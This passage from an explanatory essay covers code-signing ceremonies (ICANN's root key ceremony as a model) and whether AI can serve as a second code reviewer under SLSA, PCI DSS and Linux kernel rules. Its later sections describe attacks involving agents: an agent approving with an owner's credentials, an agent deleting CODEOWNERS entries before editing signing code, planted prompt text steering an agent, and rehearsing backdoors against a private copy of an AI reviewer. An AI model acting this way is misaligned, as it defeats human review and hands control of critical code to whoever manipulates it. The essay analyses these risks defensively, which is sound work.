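Reading the hash aloud would not catch an attacker who altered the file at Verisign before anyone computed the hash, since the representative would read out the altered file's hash. The software gives some protection against this. It checks that whoever made the file has the private halves of the keys in it, and looks for proof that connects the file with the previous quarter's. The short key numbers on the screen are much weaker evidence, because they run only to 65,535 and an attacker could easily generate keys until one had the right number.

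The laptop is the most worrying item. A doctored operating system could display the right words and then make the HSM sign an extra key for the attacker. It could also leave the signing request out of the logs, because the laptop records those too. Verisign verifies the signatures it receives after the ceremony, but this would not reveal an extra one that the attacker kept. The attacker would also have to get that signature out of the room, probably by hiding it on one of the USB sticks, since the laptop has no network connection.

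ICANN's main defence is openness about the software. It publishes the operating system's source code and designed the system as a reproducible build, so outsiders can check the official version in their own time, which no officer can do during the ceremony. ICANN also films its tests of new laptops, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 57* includes the footage. This openness works only if some outsiders check the software, and a hash that the laptop computes for its own DVD can't replace their checks.

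Both sites are in the United States, and APNIC's writer worries that the government could restrict access and prevent officers from other countries from doing their job. The writer raises the possibility of a site near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore.

### Why people pay attention

Anthropic's testers, who caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, could reach their fiftieth prompt in one sitting. ICANN took more than a decade to hold fifty ceremonies, and a crypto officer can usually attend only two a year because each officer serves one site. Participants travel a long way for one decision and have time to read the script beforehand, though they may still get bored during the four-hour ceremony.

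The decision is also small, and the hash makes it easier in a way that a person reading code can't rely on, because changing a single character in Verisign's file would change nearly all 32 words. An attacker with an ordinary computer could try variations of a malicious file until the first four words matched, which would take about 4.3 billion (256⁴) attempts, but couldn't feasibly match all 32. A listener can therefore miss several words and still notice a substitution, as long as she doesn't stop after the first few.

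Participants can compare events with the script. The administrator must document any departure from it as an exception and deal with it after consulting a witness. Participants evidently notice departures, since a crypto officer writes in LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing* (2025) that ceremony 57 was the first in his two years without an exception. Most exceptions are probably mundane, so this is better evidence of careful record-keeping than of an ability to stop an attack. Nobody seems to have tested whether participants would object to a wrong list of words, and after dozens of correct lists they surely expect the next one to match.

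Being watched should also discourage officers from accepting a mismatch, since auditors are present and the ceremony is filmed and broadcast. No contract binds the officers to serve ICANN, so they can refuse to continue without risking their jobs.

### A ceremony for a company's signing code

A company can't hold a ceremony for every change. If the ten engineers in the earlier example held one each day for their 200 lines of critical code, they would soon start approving changes without checking them. They could keep reading those lines daily and reserve the ceremony for the few releases that change the list of trusted keys, the rules about who may request a signature, or the code that verifies signatures. Twelve such ceremonies a year, each taking three people an hour, would take 36 hours of people's time. ICANN's four yearly ceremonies take at least 144 hours, not counting travel.

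New code can do anything, so it is harder to check than Verisign's file, which has the same form every quarter and which software can mostly check. A matching hash shows only that everyone has the same file, so the engineers have to read the change before the ceremony, with as much time as they need. The ceremony then confirms that the code they read is the code the company releases.

Suppose an agent has rewritten the function that checks signatures on software updates, and three engineers have read it. Each uses a reproducible build to compile the program on her own computer from the version she read, and they compare the hashes on a call. The release server requires signatures from two of the three, made with hardware tokens that must be touched to sign, so that an agent with access to an engineer's account can't approve its own work. The server has to count the signatures itself, as a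 TUF client does.

The engineers should prepare a fallback at the same ceremony, as ICANN did in August. They could build and sign a release that restores the old function, and keep it ready. It needs a higher version number than the new release, because a well-designed updater won't install an older version. The fallback may not reach a computer if the new function rejects every update there, so the company should first release the change to a few machines that it can repair by hand. If a security fix can't wait until the next monthly date, the engineers can use the same script and threshold at short notice.

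Independent witnesses are harder for a company to copy, because the three engineers probably have the same manager, who may want the release out by Friday. The company could invite an auditor or somebody from another department, and let that person stop the ceremony without proving that anything is wrong. It could also test the participants once or twice a year by giving the person who reads out the hash a sheet for a different file and seeing whether anyone objects before the tokens come out.

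## Can an AI be the second reviewer? What standards and projects say

In the monthly ceremony described above, the release server requires two engineers' signatures, so neither can ship a new signature check alone. This is an example of the two-person rule, under which nobody should be able to put code into production without another person's agreement. Banks apply the same rule to large payments. In software, the second person may notice a mistake, and a dishonest engineer needs an accomplice.

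When an agent writes the code, it is no longer obvious who the other person is. If an engineer tells an agent what to write and then approves the result, two parties have worked on the change, but she controlled both steps. Meta avoids the question for code covered by financial reporting law by keeping that code out of RADAR. The texts that other organisations follow differ on whether the second party has to be human.

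### SLSA requires two people

The SLSA framework, whose build levels bear on the TanStack attack, also has four levels for source code. Level 1 requires a version control system. Level 2 adds a history that nobody can rewrite, with a record of who made each change and how. Level 3 also requires the system to enforce the organisation's own rules, such as that tests must pass before a merge. Level 4 adds two-party review.

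At level 4, SLSA's *Source* requires "two or more trusted persons" to agree to a change before it merges. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an AI reviewer can't be one of them. The organisation can still require an AI reviewer's approval in addition to theirs.

The two people can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. If an engineer writes and uploads a change herself, one colleague has to review it, but if an agent submits the same change from its own account, two people have to review it because the uploader isn't a person. A company would need one fewer reviewer if engineers submitted their agents' work under their own names, but then the record would no longer show which changes agents wrote.

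SLSA also lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from the rule permanently. Its examples are Dependabot, which updates packages, and bots that copy code between repositories. A robot qualifies only if nobody can unilaterally influence its identity or code. An author agent fits this definition poorly, because one person can change what it does by writing its prompt or planting text in a file it reads. But the definition doesn't mention prompts, so a company could argue otherwise. Exempting an agent would waive two-person review for its changes without making the agent a reviewer.

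The approvals must cover the final version, so people have to review any edits the author makes before then. The system must clearly show reviewers what would change, but it can't ensure that they read it. SLSA recommends, but doesn't require, that reviews cover security.

### PCI DSS permits automated review

PCI DSS is the security standard for organisations that handle payment-card data. Its requirement for independent review, 6.2.3.1, as reproduced on WithPCI's page, applies only if a company reviews its code manually before release. The reviewers must then be people other than the "originating code author" who know about code review and secure coding, and management must also approve the change. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* explains that "management" can be anyone formally accountable for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer. Manual review of one engineer's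 change therefore takes three people, including the author.

But the parent requirement, also on WithPCI, allows manual reviews, automated ones or a combination. An AI reviewer is presumably an automated process, so the rule about independent people and managers applies to a company that has a colleague read the code but not to one that relies on AI alone. The standard was probably written with static analysis tools in mind, not software that could take over the colleague's whole job.

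A person will usually still have to sign off on the release, because PCI DSS requirement 6.5.1 calls for documented approval of production changes by authorised parties. That person need not have read the code. Organisations can also set stricter rules for themselves. Stanford University IT's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews policy*, which seems to follow an older edition of the standard, unconditionally requires review by individuals other than the author.

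### The Linux kernel requires a submitter who understands the code

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, email their changes to maintainers, who decide whether to accept them. Each contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only humans can legally certify this. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. When an AI assistant finds a bug, a person must send the report.

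The policy therefore names a human as the submitter, not as the second reviewer. The second person is usually the maintainer who accepts the change, though this policy doesn't require a second person.

The Linux kernel is stricter than SLSA about what the human has to know. Its *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* require submitters to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without reviewing it in detail. Maintainers may also ask for an explanation or more tests, or give AI-generated work lower priority than other submissions.

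The Linux kernel has relaxed its rules on labelling AI-assisted changes. Contributors once had to add an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and model version. A later version of the policy asked only for the word "LLM". *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the maintainers decided in October to drop the line altogether. They still want contributors to explain how they made a change, but in the email that introduces it rather than in the permanent log. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI-written code caused a defect. Dropping the label makes it harder to compare AI authors with human ones, but it matters less for accountability, since the submitter's name stays in the log.

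In a study cited by Rahman and colleagues, Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78 per cent allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74 per cent required human involvement.

### Three ways to approve the same change

Suppose an agent edits the rule for who may request a signature from a company's signing service. Lena and Omar are the code owners. The table applies the three texts to different ways of approving the edit, as if each governed the company's code.

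| How the company approves the change | SLSA level 4 | PCI DSS | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena directs the agent, reads its change and approves it | Fails, because only one person has agreed | Passes if the agent counts as the author and a manager also approves; fails if Lena counts as the author | Lena may submit it, and a maintainer decides |
| One agent writes the change and another approves it | Fails, unless the company exempts the author agent | Probably passes as an automated review | Fails, because no human has signed off |
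| One agent writes it, another reviews it, and Omar signs without reading | Fails if Omar is the only person; passes on paper if Lena submitted it | The AI review may pass, but Omar's signature is not a manual review | Fails, because the person who signed has not reviewed it |

PCI DSS is ambiguous about Lena because it assumes that whoever decides what code to write also writes it. A company should count the person who directs an agent as the author of its changes. Otherwise Lena, or a thief using her account, could tell the agent to change the code so that one more program can request signatures, and could then approve that change as an independent reviewer.

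The arrangement with two agents is harder to judge. For honest mistakes, the AI reviewer may do better than a busy colleague. Against a dishonest engineer, it depends on who controls the reviewer. If Lena can edit its instructions, she can still act alone. Even if she can't, she may be able to run a copy of the same model privately and try out different versions of her back door until one gets through. Suppose the reviewer misses any given version 10 per cent of the time, and its misses are independent. With 20 versions, her chance of finding at least one that passes is:

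1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

She then submits only that one. She could not rehearse like this on Omar, who would become suspicious after the second strange request. An AI reviewer is therefore a better substitute for a colleague in catching mistakes than in forcing her to find an accomplice.

Omar leaves the most misleading record when he signs a change without reading it. If Lena submitted the change, the log shows that two authorised people agreed to it, and no program can tell from the log that only one of them knew what it did. The log would be genuine, like TanStack's build records. If Lena knows that Omar doesn't read changes, she can get his signature without persuading him of anything.

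### How a repository can insist on a person

GitHub can require a certain number of approvals before a merge, but Anthropic warns its customers that a bot's approval can count towards that number. A company that requires one approval and then installs an AI reviewer that is allowed to approve may unintentionally stop requiring human review.

The remedy is to require approval from a code owner and to make sure that all the owners are people. GitHub reads their names from a file called `CODEOWNERS`, which might look like this:

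```
*            @shop/engineers
/signing/    @lena @omar
/.github/    @lena @omar
```

When several lines match a file, the last one applies. Any engineer on the team can approve an ordinary change, but Lena or Omar must approve changes to the signing code or the `.github` folder. That folder holds the settings for automated checks and, in this example, the ownership file.

GitHub doesn't let people approve changes they submitted, so if Lena submits the agent's change, Omar has to approve it. But if the agent submits the change from its own account, Lena can approve what she told it to write. Requiring two approvals might not help, because an AI reviewer could give the other one. The simplest solution is for Lena to submit the agent's finished change under her own name and note in the description that an agent wrote it.

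Anthropic recommends several other settings, each of which blocks a way to bypass the owner. The last row of the table follows from Anthropic's advice to give every file an owner.

| Setting | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Every file has an owner | A bot approves a change to a new folder that nobody owns |
| New commits cancel earlier approvals | Omar approves, the agent adds another edit, and the company merges code he has not seen |
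| Nobody can bypass the rules | An administrator, or a bot with an administrator's rights, merges without approval |
| Agents cannot use the owners' credentials | An agent approves in Omar's name, as one did in Manji's at Bashi AI |
| People own the ownership file | An agent removes the line for `/signing/` and then edits the signing code |

The attack in the last row takes two changes, one to remove the owners and another to edit their code, because GitHub applies the ownership file already in the shared codebase, not the version in the proposed change. But if any engineer may approve edits to the ownership file, a reviewer could mistake the first change for tidying up. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, also recommends named reviewers for the files that instruct coding agents, because a bad instruction there affects everything an agent writes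 afterwards.

If every new push cancels earlier approvals, agents that keep pushing small corrections can wear out the code owners. Omar would have to approve the same change five times, and he might have stopped reading it by the fifth. Anthropic describes a better order, in which Claude deals with failed tests and review comments until only the code owner's approval is missing.

An administrator can still switch the rules off, merge a change and switch them on again. SLSA discourages this but doesn't prevent it. An organisation that lets a rule lapse can claim to have enforced it only from a new starting point, and customers learn of the lapse only if the system records it accurately. For critical code, a company could require two administrators to agree to any change in the settings, or alert someone who reports to neither of them.

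### What a signature is worth if nobody understood the code

In May 2026, the kernel's developers argued about whether an AI can approve changes. Sashiko, an AI reviewer that Google runs for the project, had marked a change "Reviewed-by", the kernel's formal statement that a reviewer finds it fit to merge. In *Stop false review statements*, Kozlowski (2026) noted that the rules call this line "a statement of opinion" and argued that a tool can't make one. Guenter Roeck, another kernel developer, replied that no rule forbade it. He had seen Sashiko find real bugs in changes that people had already marked "Reviewed-by", and he trusted its reviews significantly more than human ones.

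Kozlowski estimated that roughly 80 to 90 per cent of Sashiko's findings were false alarms, while Roeck thought that roughly 80 to 90 per cent were right. Neither gave a count. Both may be accurate about their own parts of the kernel, because Tabba (2026) writes in *Citation Needed* that Sashiko finds real bugs but also invents them in difficult parts of the code. Posch reports that kernel developers have since begun running several models on each change to filter out invented findings.

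Kozlowski's argument rests on the wording of the rules, so the project could answer it with a new label. Tso (2026), in *Re: Stop false review statements*, suggested "Scanned-by" followed by the model's name, though he noted that this would not show what the scan had found. Laurent Pinchart raised a more substantial objection in the same discussion. A junior reviewer's approvals may be worth little at first, but they become more valuable as the reviewer learns from corrections. Sashiko doesn't learn from the people who correct it, although its developers can improve it.

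A broader argument is that accountability needs a person. Colleagues can ask Omar why he approved a change, and he can lose their trust or his job over it, so he has a reason to refuse a change he doubts. An AI reviewer has nothing to lose, and no customer or court can hold it responsible. OWASP concludes that every AI-written change needs a human owner and that AI approval does not replace human review.

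This is a good argument for having one person answer for each change, but not for requiring two. Lena directed the agent, so she can answer for what it wrote. Omar is involved because Lena might be mistaken or dishonest, and his review only helps if he would notice.

Critics of compulsory sign-off therefore have a point when they say that a signature without understanding only assigns blame. If Omar approves unread code, the company knows whom to blame for a breach but is no better protected against one. It may be worse off, because managers who see his name on every change have less reason to pay for other checks. The prospect of blame could plausibly make Omar read more carefully next time if he has 200 lines a day to read and may refuse any of them, but not if he has 10,000.

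The kernel's condition that a person be able to defend the code is more useful than a signature because colleagues can test it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 55.6 per cent of respondents said that if newcomers seemed to be just handing over AI-written changes, they would have them show that they understood the code before anyone reviewed it. A written explanation no longer proves much, since an agent can write that too. But a colleague could pick one of Omar's approvals at random each week and ask him, without notice, which programs the change newly allows to request a signature. If he doesn't know, the company should withdraw the approval and find out whether he had the time to read the change.
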